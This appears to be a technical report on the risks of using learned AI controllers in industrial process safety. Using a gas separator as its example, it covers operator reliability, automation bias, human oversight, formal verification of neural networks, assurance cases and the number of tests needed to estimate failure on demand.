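The learned controller was trained in a simulator where larger commands freed sticking valves. As the valve's friction grows, the controller sends increasingly large commands and holds the pressure at 70 bar for another three days, so the operator sees a steady pressure and no alarm. Then one closing command makes the valve jump too far and jam. Much less gas can leave, and the pressure rises by 1.25 bar a minute. It climbs from 75 to 80 bar in only four minutes, and the operator has just finished diagnosing the fault when the trip acts.

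Conventional controllers also correct for small valve faults, so the problem is one of degree. The longer a controller can compensate, the worse the fault may be when the operator first learns of it.

A procedure that tells the operator to cut the inflow before looking for the cause would save the three minutes of diagnosis. The response would then take three minutes, with only one minute to spare. If the owner does not trust that margin, the analyst has to assume that the operator always fails in such cases. If these cases make up a quarter of all demands, the operator fails on 32.5% of demands (all of that quarter and a tenth of the rest). At the highest demand rate that the separator can tolerate, 0.2 a year, the vessel would fail 3.25 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, more than three times the tolerable frequency.

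### Why the credit stops at ten

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an operator who has to act as part of the safety-related system. It typically assumes that the operator of a well-designed system fails on one demand in ten. The usual limit on credit for operator action, a risk reduction factor of 10, therefore already presumes good alarms and training. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* attributes this caution to the variability of human performance and allows more credit only if a human reliability analysis supports it.

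The limit can also apply to the operator and the control system together. Slides by HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) include operator actions in the definition of the basic process control system, which has a similar limit. On this definition, an owner cannot claim one factor of 10 for the control system and another for the operator who works through it.

Showing through drills that operators rarely fail takes a long time. Even if drills were perfectly realistic, it would take 29 in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that operators fail on fewer than one demand in ten, and 149 to show that they fail on fewer than one in 50. A plant that drills each of 20 operators once a year would need more than seven years to complete 149 drills. Drills are also not perfectly realistic, because operators who expect one are more alert than operators on an ordinary night.

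Real demands also tend to come when it is harder for an operator to respond. Johnsen and Park note that the accidents at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal all happened between midnight and five in the morning, and that high workload and many alarms contributed to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. When the Norwegian regulator audited offshore alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks. An operator failure rate estimated in calm conditions would be too low for a control room with dozens of active alarms.

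### Attention and automation bias

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on. Johnsen and Park use the common division into three levels: perceiving the important signs, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. They cite an analysis of 23 accidents involving offshore supply ships, in which poor awareness at the perception level contributed to 13.

Markussen and colleagues describe how operators lose awareness of the process when they only watch automation do the work. They may become complacent or develop *automation bias*, the assumption that the system is probably right. When the automation fails, they have to work out what the process is doing while bringing it under control. The more reliable the system is, the less likely operators are to take over in a critical situation.

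Experiments support parts of this account, though few of them resemble a control room. One exception is *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant. Four groups had increasing levels of support, from an unfiltered alarm list to AI advice. In the hardest scenario, they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms.

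In that scenario, the group with prioritised alarms let the reactor overheat less often than the group without (p = 0.034) and held out longer before the temperature spiked (p = 0.002). In two easier scenarios without an alarm flood, the error rates did not differ significantly. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen did not significantly change the outcome of the hardest scenario. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between the first two groups, so chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. They found seven, which makes a real effect likely, but the result on overheating is not strong evidence by itself.

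Other experiments measure how often people accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an AI-supported identification task. When the AI was wrong on an easy case, the odds that a West Point participant followed it were about 0.39 times those for the public (95% interval roughly 0.19 to 0.81). The study adjusted for age, sex and performance in practice rounds, but the groups may differ in other ways, so military training is only one possible explanation. Participants' background in AI made no clear difference.

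The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. This is a reason to let the separator's operator cut the inflow with one command instead of having to go through several screens.

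These results may overstate the problem for trained operators. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When domain experts did tasks that matched their jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. But judging one recommendation at a time is different from supervising a controller that has worked well for months, which is when complacency becomes a problem.

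The effect of time pressure is also unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI support for pathologists, describes earlier research on time pressure and workload as inconclusive, with effects that may depend on the task. An owner therefore cannot use a failure rate from one of these experiments in the separator's risk calculation.

### Handing over control

An operator who recognises the problem still has to take control from the AI. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, consider this handover the main hazard of shared control. They list ways in which it can go wrong:

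- The AI asks for help too late, when the process is already in a critical phase.
- The AI stops monitoring before the operator has fully taken over.
- The operator takes over without understanding the current state of the process.
- The operator starts the takeover but does not complete it.
- The operator returns control while the condition that required a takeover still exists.

One example of an incomplete takeover is a 2010 incident at the US nuclear plant Arkansas Nuclear One. A control rod was not fully transferred from automatic to manual control, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

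Drilling has the same problem, because conditions in a well can change quickly and nobody can measure all of them directly. Havtil reports on a 2026 article by Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute NORCE, *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems*. It works through three "what if" scenarios:

- An autonomous system makes real-time drilling decisions from uncertain data. The driller has too little insight into the system to intervene in time.
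- An AI system runs managed pressure drilling, a method that actively controls the pressure in the well, while the operator only supervises. The operator loses track of the situation because the basis for the system's decisions is not visible enough.
- A planning tool built on a language model produces a plan with errors. People who do not understand the model's limitations use it incorrectly.

The scenarios describe possible events, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often.

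Mihai and colleagues conclude that people who run the operation need to know how uncertain the data are and what the system is doing, while people in a more supervisory role need to know the system's limitations. On the separator, the operator might see the uncertainty of the pressure estimate and the next valve movement, while the engineer responsible for the controller would know which slug sizes its training covered. Giving everyone all the information would make the important signs easy to miss. Mihai and colleagues also want software to detect and flag cases where systems from different suppliers assess the same situation differently.

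For the handover to the operator, Mihai recommends *Safe Mode Management*. The system puts the process in a temporary safe state and holds it there while the operator works out what is happening, rather than shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator at once. *Drilling Process Protection*, from D-WIS, an industry project on a standard interface for drilling automation, specifies that this state lasts at least "a few tens of seconds".

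That time is short compared with the two to ten minutes that Johnsen and Park allow for understanding an unexpected situation. It may be enough for a driller who was following the operation closely, but hardly for one who was not. On the separator, a safe mode could reduce the inflow until the pressure stopped rising and hold that state for ten minutes or longer.

Safe mode is also limited by what triggers it. As D-WIS defines it, safe mode starts when an automated control function fails or an external application loses its connection to the rig's operating system. The separator's learned controller ran normally for the three days it masked the sticking valve, so neither condition would have applied. D-WIS therefore also includes functions that monitor the process itself for abnormal situations and respond immediately.

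### The dispute over human oversight

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can monitor them and intervene. Similarly, *On human terms*, a 2025 feature by the Norwegian regulator Havtil about AI at Equinor, calls critical thinking and human control crucial to success.

Ringstad and colleagues, all from Equinor, object that proposals for managing AI risk rely too much on operators "as the ultimate barrier" and take for granted that human oversight and meaningful control are possible. Jan Tore Ludvigsen, who co-wrote the paper, is also the expert in Havtil's feature, where he argues that AI should process data and people should make the judgements that depend on context. The two positions are compatible because an operator can be essential to running a plant but a poor last defence against an accident.

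Markussen and colleagues expect human oversight to remain essential because AI performs poorly in new and complex situations. But they warn that operators who keep accepting a system's proposals can become "button pushers" who no longer supervise it adequately.

Johnsen and Park would replace the goal of oversight with *meaningful human control*, which they define as the ability of a system of people, technology and organisation to be under human control, within the limits of human abilities. This makes designers responsible for analysing the operator's tasks, testing the alarms with users and giving the operator enough time. If an accident happens because the operator had only a few minutes to understand a new situation, investigators should look for a design fault before blaming the operator.

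A display that lets the operator monitor the learned controller and a button that stops it may provide oversight in the legal sense, but they receive no credit in the risk calculation if the operator needs six minutes to respond and has only four. For the separator, whether the operator can respond in time is the better standard because the owner can check it. Oversight is more useful for slower decisions, such as taking the controller out of service after a week of unusual valve movements.

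### Explanations, alarms or automatic activation

One way to address these problems is to make the AI easier to understand. Markussen and colleagues distinguish *explainability*, which gives the reasons for an output, from *transparency*, which shows what the system is doing now and plans to do next. They consider both important for supervision. But if an operator has to recognise a dangerous state from raw measurements, they think insight into the process is usually far more valuable than insight into the algorithm.

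The example of the sticking valve supports them. The controller could display a correct explanation that it was sending a larger command because the pressure had responded too slowly, but only an operator who knew the valve would conclude that the valve was about to jam. Explanations also take time to read, and Markussen and colleagues warn that fluent text from a language model can make people more inclined to agree with it.

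Alarms from independent sensors would help more. A position sensor on the outlet valve, wired separately from the controller, could raise an alarm whenever the valve was not in the commanded position. That alarm would sound on the first day, giving the operator three days to send a technician instead of four minutes to cut the inflow. But each new alarm further divides the operator's attention, so it needs a defined action and a priority. The position alarm also gives no useful warning if the controller abruptly closes a working valve, because the valve's position then matches the command.

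The remaining option is to activate the barrier automatically instead of relying on the operator, which may become necessary when a control function uses AI. Markussen and colleagues urge the industry to explore more automation of independent barriers. The cost of the learned controller should include any extra sensors and safety logic.

Suppose that an automatic function on the separator closes the well valves at 76 bar, with its own transmitter and logic. It skips the diagnosis, and because no person has to activate it, the limit on human action does not apply. If the supplier develops it to SIL 1 and it fails on 0.02 of demands, it can replace the operator's 0.1 in the calculation. Even with a learned controller that causes 0.5 demands a year, the vessel's failure frequency is then

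0.5 × 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year,

which is half the tolerable frequency.

The result depends on which valves the function closes and how fast they close. If the function closed the trip's inlet valve instead of the well valves, one stuck valve would disable both the function and the trip. If that valve fails on 0.4% of demands, the vessel's failure frequency would be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, 20 times the tolerable figure. Well valves that take a minute to close can stop a pressure rise of 1.25 bar a minute, but not one of 0.5 bar a second, which goes from 76 to 80 bar in eight seconds. For rises that fast, the analyst can give slow valves no more credit than the operator.

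Automatic activation also causes some needless shutdowns and gives operators less practice. Johnsen and Park cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators need more training as automation increases, because they intervene so rarely. The separator's operators would still have to handle whatever the automatic function did not cover.

In drilling, automatic functions cannot recognise many hazards, because a few measurements do not describe every dangerous condition in a well. For these hazards, the operator has to remain a barrier, with a risk reduction factor of at most 10. If the operation needs more risk reduction than that, the company has to restrict it, for example by keeping people out of the danger zone or by drilling only when conditions leave enough time to respond.

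## Verifying a learned component before use

Barriers, monitors and operators limit the harm from a learned component's mistakes. The owner still needs evidence of how the component will behave, especially if it performs a safety function and the supplier claims a safety integrity level (SIL) for that function.

### How conventional software earns a SIL

The calculated PFD of the separator's trip comes from the failure rates of its transmitter, logic unit and valve. The calculation does not include the logic unit's program, although a mistake in that program could disable the trip. The reasoning appears in a 2025 IEC draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 Part 3, which states that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but that a supplier that has met all the standard's requirements may claim that a function achieves its target failure rate.

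A strict process thus replaces the missing number. For the trip, it could run as follows:

1. The hazard study produces a requirement: close the inlet valve when the pressure passes 80 bar.
2. Engineers turn this into a software specification, which also covers cases such as a lost transmitter signal.
3. A programmer writes the code under strict rules, often in a restricted language.
4. A reviewer traces each requirement to the lines that carry it out, and each line back to a requirement.
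5. Testers check the separate modules, then the whole program on its hardware, with readings such as 79.9 and 80.1 bar.
6. An independent assessor examines the records.

Engineers call this sequence the *V-model* because it descends from requirements to code, then climbs back through tests of larger and larger parts. The standard grades its techniques by *systematic capability*, a four-level measure of confidence that the developers have avoided or controlled systematic faults. An element in a SIL 3 function normally needs level 3.

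This argument has a weak point even for ordinary code. According to IEC, the requirements rest on practical experience and judgement in industry. They do not come from measurements showing that SIL 3 rules produce ten times fewer failures than SIL 2 rules. Engineers accept it because written programs have a long record under such rules, but trained models have no comparable record.

### Which steps fail for a trained model

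Suppose a supplier replaces the 80 bar trip threshold with a neural network that detects dangerous pressure rises early. The hazard study and much of the specification stay the same. Verification becomes difficult at the code stage, because nobody writes the rule for when to trip. Training sets perhaps 10,000 numerical weights, and the program only does multiplications and additions with them.

A reviewer can confirm that a neural network's code does the arithmetic correctly, but this doesn't show that the network does its intended task, because its behaviour depends on the learned weights. No single weight implements the requirement to close the valve, so the reviewer can't trace that requirement to a specific part of the network. Code coverage, the share of lines that the tests have executed, reveals untested branches in a conventional program. It isn't informative for a typical network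 because the first test runs every line.

The National Academies point out that the training examples used in place of a specification are always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that the component responds smoothly, meaning that its response to an input between two examples lies between its responses to those examples, but training does not guarantee this.

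Developers therefore need other evidence. The separator's pressure controller needs no SIL, but it is a convenient example because it has few inputs. A fire camera would need the same kinds of evidence, and each would be harder to produce.

### Operating conditions and data

The developers first specify the conditions in which the controller must work, such as the range of inflow, the temperature, the largest slug and the friction in the outlet valve. The National Academies favour a catalogue that divides these conditions into an exhaustive set of scenarios. The separator's catalogue might contain start-up, steady flow, an arriving slug, a sticking valve, a newly opened well and a faulty transmitter. A self-driving car would need a much longer catalogue.

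The catalogue shows which situations the developers considered, but not whether they missed any. The National Academies suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, and they treat good agreement among the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. For the separator, agreement would be weak evidence if every team had started from the same hazard study.

Each scenario then needs its own data requirements for how many examples the developers must collect and how the examples must vary. Slugs differ in size, speed and gas content, and the valve's friction changes how the vessel responds. Ten values for each of these four quantities give 10,000 combinations.

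To estimate how much data is enough, developers can plot a *learning curve*, which shows how the error falls as the training set grows. Suppose the controller mishandles 8% of simulated slugs after training on 1,000 of them, and 4% after training on 4,000. If halving the error always takes four times the data, reaching 1% requires 64,000 slugs. The National Academies describe the choice of target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the remaining errors and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the design. For example, the separator's owner might spend less on a better pressure monitor than on simulating the last few thousand slugs.

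A simulator can produce 64,000 slugs overnight, but the curve then describes only errors on simulated slugs. If these compress the gas more slowly than real slugs do, simulating more of them will not help. The developers therefore have to compare the simulator with recordings from the plant, particularly in the rare situations for which recordings are scarce.

A trained component also tends to handle rare situations poorly, because training minimises the average error and a few mishandled slugs hardly affect that average. Developers can counter this by giving errors in dangerous scenarios more weight during training.

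ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for AI in cars, gives data sets their own life cycle, much like a product's, with a safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. A safety analysis of the separator's data might show that transmitter A had read 2 bar too low for a month, so the network learned false pressures from that month's recordings.

### The training record

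The training record identifies the data, simulator, reward, software versions and settings that produced the installed network. After an accident, an investigator can use it to repeat the training and check whether the data included a particular slug. Standards Australia lists another tool in the contents of TR 5469, a failure mode and effects analysis of offline training. In such an analysis, engineers work out how each step of the training could go wrong, for instance if someone loads last year's data by mistake.

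The record should include the networks that the developers rejected. Suppose they train 20 networks, each of which truly mishandles 2% of slugs, and test each on 1,000 slugs. Some will do better than others by chance, and the best will typically show an error rate of about 1.2%. If the developers report only that result, they understate the network's error by about 40%. Testing the chosen network on a new set of slugs, not used to choose between networks, corrects the mistake.

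Developers also need evidence that their training tools are reliable, because a fault in a tool can introduce errors into the network's weights. ISO devotes a separate chapter to confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, and IEC's draft has a binding annex on offline software tools in general. But even a perfect record from qualified tools only establishes how the network was produced, and developers could follow every step correctly and still train a network that closes the valve at the wrong moment.

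### Test design

Like conventional safety engineers, the National Academies want a separate team to verify the learned component. They also want that team to specify and collect its own data. The team should report results for each scenario, because an overall figure can hide failures in a rare scenario, such as a sticking valve.

Tests also have to expose *shortcuts*, patterns in the data that give the right answer for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. The separator's controller could make a similar mistake if the temperature always fell just before a simulated slug arrived. It might learn to react to the temperature and then miss a warm slug. Testers can check for this by changing only the temperature in a recorded episode and seeing whether the valve command changes when it should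 not.

If the component reports its own uncertainty, the team has to check that as well. For example, if it gives 99% ranges for pressure, the true pressure must fall inside those ranges 99% of the time. This check needs data that closely resemble real operation, since ranges that fit simulated data may be far too narrow in the plant.

Some errors appear only over time. The National Academies warn that controllers trained by reinforcement learning can behave unstably. On the separator, each valve command might look reasonable for the current reading while the pressure swings further with every correction. Testers therefore have to run the controller with the vessel, first in simulation and then in the plant.

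No test programme can be exhaustive, so Markussen and colleagues do not accept passed tests as sufficient evidence of safety for any safety-critical software. They do not consider years of trouble-free operation sufficient either.

### Robustness checks

A robustness check changes the inputs slightly and measures how much the output moves. The controller's team could shift every pressure reading by up to 0.5 bar, the transmitter's tolerance, and look for jumps in the valve command. They could also add noise to a signal, delay it or freeze it.

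Image networks do badly on the hardest version of this check, in which an attacker chooses the change. The National Academies found that the best networks on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark, stayed correct on little more than 70% of images under attack. An attacker has far fewer ways to hide a change when a controller has only four or five inputs, so the two results are not comparable. This check matters much more for the camera than for the controller.

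Trying many small changes can reveal a weakness but cannot rule one out, because a dangerous value may lie between two that the testers tried. For small networks, a mathematical proof can cover the untested values as well.

### Proving a limit on the output

*Formal verification* attempts to prove that the network obeys a rule for every input in a range. One example is a rule the separator already applies as an output limit, that the outlet valve must stay at least 30% open above 73 bar.

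The smallest useful example has one input and two hidden neurons. Let x be the pressure reading minus 70 bar. Each neuron passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero:

- a = max(0, x − 1)
- b = max(0, x − 4)
- valve opening in per cent = 20 + 10a − 8b

Between 73 and 80 bar, x runs from 3 to 10, so a lies between 2 and 9 and b between 0 and 6. Combining the smallest a with the largest b gives a lower limit of 20 + 20 − 48 = −8% for the opening. This limit is correct but useless, because a is smallest at 73 bar and b is largest at 80 bar, so the two values never occur together.

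The remedy is to split the range and repeat the calculation for each part:

| Pressure | a | b | Opening is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73–74 bar | 2 to 3 | 0 | 40% |
| 74–76 bar | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 34% |
| 76–78 bar | 5 to 7 | 2 to 4 | 38% |
| 78–80 bar | 7 to 9 | 4 to 6 | 42% |

Every part stays above 30%, which proves the rule for all pressures from 73 to 80 bar, including those that no test would try. The true minimum is 40%, at 73 bar, so the calculated 34% is somewhat cautious. If the rule had required 45%, the search would have found that the network breaks it at 73 bar. Such an input is called a *counterexample*, and developers can use it immediately.

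Larger networks make the search harder. Each neuron of this type either passes on a value or outputs zero, so two neurons allow at most four patterns, but 300 allow up to 2³⁰⁰. Practical tools track how the neurons depend on the same inputs, which gives tighter limits, and split the range only where necessary, but they can still run out of time before reaching an answer.

### From the valve to the vessel

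The rule concerns one valve command, but the owner cares about the pressure. A *closed-loop* proof addresses the pressure by combining the network with a model of the plant.

This calculation assumes that gas leaves in proportion to the valve opening, that an opening of 40% balances full inflow, and that at full inflow the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a second when the valve is shut. At full inflow and an opening of v per cent, the pressure changes by 0.5 × (1 − v/40) bar a second. The table guarantees an opening of at least 42% between 78 and 80 bar, so the pressure falls in that range. If the pressure starts below 78 bar and the valve responds at once, it therefore cannot rise above 78 bar, and the controller never causes a trip.

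This is a strong result from a short calculation. Its limits are just as definite:

- **The property.** A network that held the valve fully open all the time would also obey the 30% rule, while the plant lost its operating pressure.
- **The plant model.** If a slug doubles the inflow, the network opens the valve to at most 62% at 80 bar. The pressure is then still rising by about 0.2 bar a second, and the trip has to act.
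- **The input range.** If the transmitter reads 12 bar too low, a true pressure of 80 bar appears as 68. That is outside the range of the proof, and the network opens the valve to only 20%.

The mathematics is correct in all three cases. Closed-loop proofs for realistic controllers have the same limits, and they also have to cover valve delays, measurement noise and several inputs. Many methods calculate the set of states the plant could reach at each time step. Each calculation slightly overestimates this set, as in the table, and over many steps the set can grow until it includes unsafe states that the plant would never reach.

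### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic case of network verification is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. An early version looked up its advice in a table that took more than two gigabytes of memory. To save space, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together took less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

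In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that could prove properties of these networks, though some proofs took hours. They proved for every network they tried that it would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Another property was false for many of the networks, and the tool produced inputs that violated it.

The work showed that engineers could verify a practical network. It did not prove that the aircraft would avoid collisions, because each property covered a single piece of advice, not the flight that followed. The networks have since become a standard benchmark in the yearly neural network verification competition, which began in 2020. Later tools can check most of the same properties much faster.

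Perception networks are still hard to verify because of their size. The National Academies conclude that methods for certifying robustness cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large, deep networks. A proof also needs a precise property, and nobody knows how to write "there is a car in this image" as a condition on pixels. The pressure controller has neither problem, so its owner has good reason to demand a proof, but the owner of the fire camera will have to rely mainly on tests.

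### The installed program and its hardware

Developers usually train a network on a powerful computer and install it on a smaller one, often after rounding the weights to save memory. Rounding changes the outputs slightly, so proofs and tests of the original network do not automatically apply to the installed version. Developers can run the same test inputs on both versions and compare the results, and should repeat any proof with the rounded weights. They also have to measure the longest time the hardware needs to produce a command.

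A hardware fault can also invalidate a proof. In the two-neuron network, a single flipped bit in the usual floating-point format can turn the weight 8 into 16. At 80 bar the opening would then be 20 + 90 − 96 = 14%, less than half of what the rule requires. A checksum over the stored weights would detect the change.

Conventional methods work well for this program and its hardware. If a supplier claims a SIL for the hardware, as IEC's draft of Part 1 would allow, the claim means only that the hardware will reliably compute the network's output, even if that output is wrong.

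### The assurance case

No single piece of this evidence is enough, so developers combine them in an *assurance case* (or safety case), a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence and reasoning. For the separator's controller, the main claim could be that it causes at most one demand in five years. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
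|---|---|---|
| The specified conditions include everything the wells can deliver | Hazard study, production records | A new well with larger slugs |
| The simulator behaves like the vessel | Comparison with recorded episodes | No recordings of the worst slugs |
| The outlet stays at least 30% open above 73 bar | Formal proof | A false pressure reading |
| The plant runs the network that the team verified | Checksum, identical tests on both computers | An undocumented update |

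The last column is the most useful because it lists what the owner should watch for. Without it, a case can easily end up containing only favourable results.

Some claims about a learned component will still be unproven when the plant starts to use it. The National Academies point out that tests of whether a component recognises unfamiliar inputs assume that the unfamiliar examples used in testing resemble those it will receive later, and nobody can check that assumption before use. The safety case should list this assumption as unproven and name a barrier that protects the plant if the assumption is wrong.

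Standards for road vehicles and autonomous products rely heavily on assurance cases. According to the National Academies, UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, builds on them. For cars, ISO says that AI applications vary so much and change so fast that it cannot provide detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. It therefore sets out principles for an argument that each project has to make for itself. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, a supplier that meets every requirement may consider the target achieved. With an assurance case, someone has to judge whether the argument is good, so the assessor's competence and independence matter even more.

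### Technology qualification in the petroleum industry

Companies on the Norwegian shelf must already collect evidence before they use new technology. Section 9 of the Facilities Regulations requires them to set criteria for developing, testing and using it, so that it meets health, safety and environmental requirements. The guidelines to that section recommend DNV's procedure DNV-RP-A203. In outline, a company defines what the technology has to do, identifies what is new about it and how it could fail, collects evidence on each type of failure, and compares the results with the requirements.

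Markussen and colleagues, themselves at DNV, give two reasons why this procedure is not enough for AI. It deals mainly with physical components and offers little guidance on software. A learned component may also change how people carry out an activity and which barriers they need, so evidence about the component alone does not show that the plant is safe. They therefore want companies to qualify the model against the requirements for the whole system, including the requirement to tell users whether the model's information is good enough to act on.

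DNV has a second recommended practice for this purpose, DNV-RP-0671, on the assurance of AI-enabled systems. It draws on Safety 4.0, a joint project on new subsea technology by four oil companies, three suppliers, two universities and DNV. According to Markussen and colleagues, that project was not aimed at AI, but it put more emphasis on the whole system and on software risk than DNV-RP-A203 does. The newer practice defines AI broadly enough to include automated reasoning without learning. Neither practice establishes a SIL, and a learned safety function would still have to meet the standards for safety functions.

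### The order to Vår Energi

The Norwegian regulator, Havtil, recently enforced the duty to qualify in an audit of the oil company Vår Energi. The audit, from 10 to 12 December 2025, covered how the company assessed, qualified and introduced automated drilling operations. Havtil found three non-conformities, in the qualification of technology, in analyses and in the handling of non-conformities. It considered them serious breaches of the regulations, both individually and together.

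On 5 February 2026, Havtil ordered the company to do two things:

1. Prepare criteria for developing, testing and using the automated drilling technologies. The criteria must represent the current conditions of use, the technology must fit solutions that are already accepted, and the qualification must demonstrate that it can meet the applicable requirements. The deadline is before the company takes the systems into use.
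2. Present a binding plan with specific measures and dates. The deadline was two weeks from the date of the letter, which was 19 February.

Havtil does not say whether any of the software uses machine learning, so the case is not evidence about learned components. But section 9 applies to all new technology, and the requirement for criteria that represent actual use would be hard for a learned controller to meet. If a supplier had trained and tested the separator's controller on a field without slugs, the results would not qualify it for a field with slugs.

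### Can a learned component hold a SIL?

The National Academies doubt that machine learning can achieve the reliability required at the highest levels. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, while the methods for conventional safety software support failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The Academies consider it essentially impossible to close this gap through statistical learning alone. They also find that current learned components are not reliable enough because training gives little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

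The comparison is less decisive than it looks because errors per image and the failure rate of a critical subsystem are different measures. If its misses were independent, the No Entry sign detector that Pai analysed could miss the sign in one image in ten and still miss fewer than one sign in 5,000. Lower SILs also allow more failures. A low-demand function at SIL 1 may fail on almost one demand in ten, so a fire camera that missed 5% of fires would be within the numerical range. The objection is much stronger for SIL 3, or for a function that works continuously.

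Even at SIL 1, a good performance figure is not enough, because the standard also sets requirements for the development process. Markussen and colleagues say that anyone who uses AI in a safety function must be able to argue that it meets the software requirements of existing safety standards, and they expect this to be very demanding. Several of those requirements, as written, have no meaning for a set of weights.

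The standards committees have not agreed on a replacement. The drafts of IEC 61508 leave the extra requirements for class II technology to ISO/IEC TS 22440 and are inconsistent about class III. For AI requirements, the draft of Part 3 only refers to outside guidance. For railways, where functions often need SIL 4, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European software standard, offers clarifications and supplementary guidance on AI.

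Part of the dispute comes from loose wording. A SIL applies to a complete safety function, so strictly speaking no component has one, whether it is hand-coded or trained. A component can have a systematic capability, and the harder question is what evidence would justify rating a neural network's systematic capability at level 1, 2 or 3.

For written code, the standard has graded lists of techniques for each level. There is no agreed list of how many scenarios, how much independent data or which proofs would justify level 2 for a network, and ISO's position on cars implies that such a list may not be possible yet. A supplier can still present a good assurance case for a function that includes a learned component, but two competent assessors could disagree about the function's level, and no rule would establish which of them was right.

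## Estimating failure probability from tests and operation

Because there is no agreed evidence for a neural network's systematic capability, a supplier may try to measure its failure probability directly. The learned detector that could replace the trip's 80 bar limit, for example, reads pressure and flow and closes the inlet valve when it detects a dangerous pressure rise. To measure its failure probability, testers present it with many such rises, called demands, and count how often it fails to trip.

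Even a fixed network has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because nobody knows which pressure rise will come next.

### Counting demands without a failure

If the detector's PFD is p, it handles one random demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that the PFD is below p, the testers need enough demands that a detector with a PFD of p would probably have failed at least once. If they accept a probability a that such a detector gets through anyway, then

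(1 − p)ⁿ = a, so n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

The confidence in the claim is 1 − a. At 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and the formula gives these numbers, rounded up. The last column, from the same binomial model, applies if the testers allow one failure.

| Claimed PFD | Range it reaches | Demands with no failure | Demands with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 |
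| Below 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Below 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

A useful approximation is three divided by the claimed PFD. For 99% confidence it is 4.6 divided by the PFD.

A detector that only just meets the claimed PFD will usually fail the test, which requires it to handle 299 demands without a failure. Even a detector with a true PFD of 0.003, well inside the SIL 2 range, has only a 41% chance of passing. At 0.001 the chance is 74%.

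The detector also gets only part of the trip's allowed PFD. If the whole trip is allowed a PFD of 0.005 and its valve accounts for 0.004, 0.001 remains for the transmitter and detector combined. The SIL 2 trip then needs a detector tested on at least 2,995 demands.

Waiting for real demands at one plant is impractical, because 299 demands at a rate of one every five years would take about 1,500 years. A test rig that needs ten minutes for each pressure rise can run 299 demands in 50 hours and 2,995 in three weeks.

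Functions in continuous use need failure-free operating time instead, roughly three divided by the failure rate to be demonstrated. To show that the learned pressure controller causes at most 0.2 demands a year, the owner would have to run it for 15 years without a demand. Showing that a continuous function meets the upper limit of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years.

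### What the formula assumes

The formula requires independent demands. If the testers take 299 pressure rises from recordings of only 30 slugs, the barrier may handle all the rises from one slug correctly or fail on all of them. In the worst case, the 299 rises count as only 30 independent demands, which support a PFD of 0.095 instead of 0.01.

The detector also has to stay the same during and after the test. Retraining produces a different network, so the old count does not apply to it.

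A person or program must judge whether each response was correct. If the judge overlooks a random 10% of failures, the effect is small, because 332 demands then provide as much evidence as 299 judged without error. The effect is much worse if the judge and the detector make the same mistake. For example, a judging program that treats every slug as harmless will mark a missed slug as correct, so no number of tests will reveal the problem.

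The demands must also form a representative sample of those the detector will meet in the plant. This is the hardest assumption to satisfy.

### After a failure

One failure raises the required number of demands by a little under 60%. The testers should decide beforehand whether they will allow a failure. If their rule is to plan for 299 demands and extend the test to 473 after one failure, a detector with a PFD of exactly 0.01 has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

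After a failure, developers will usually want to repair the fault and start a new count of failure-free demands. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. They started by assuming that every probability of failure on demand (PFD) is equally likely. To claim with 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed, they needed 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 with one.

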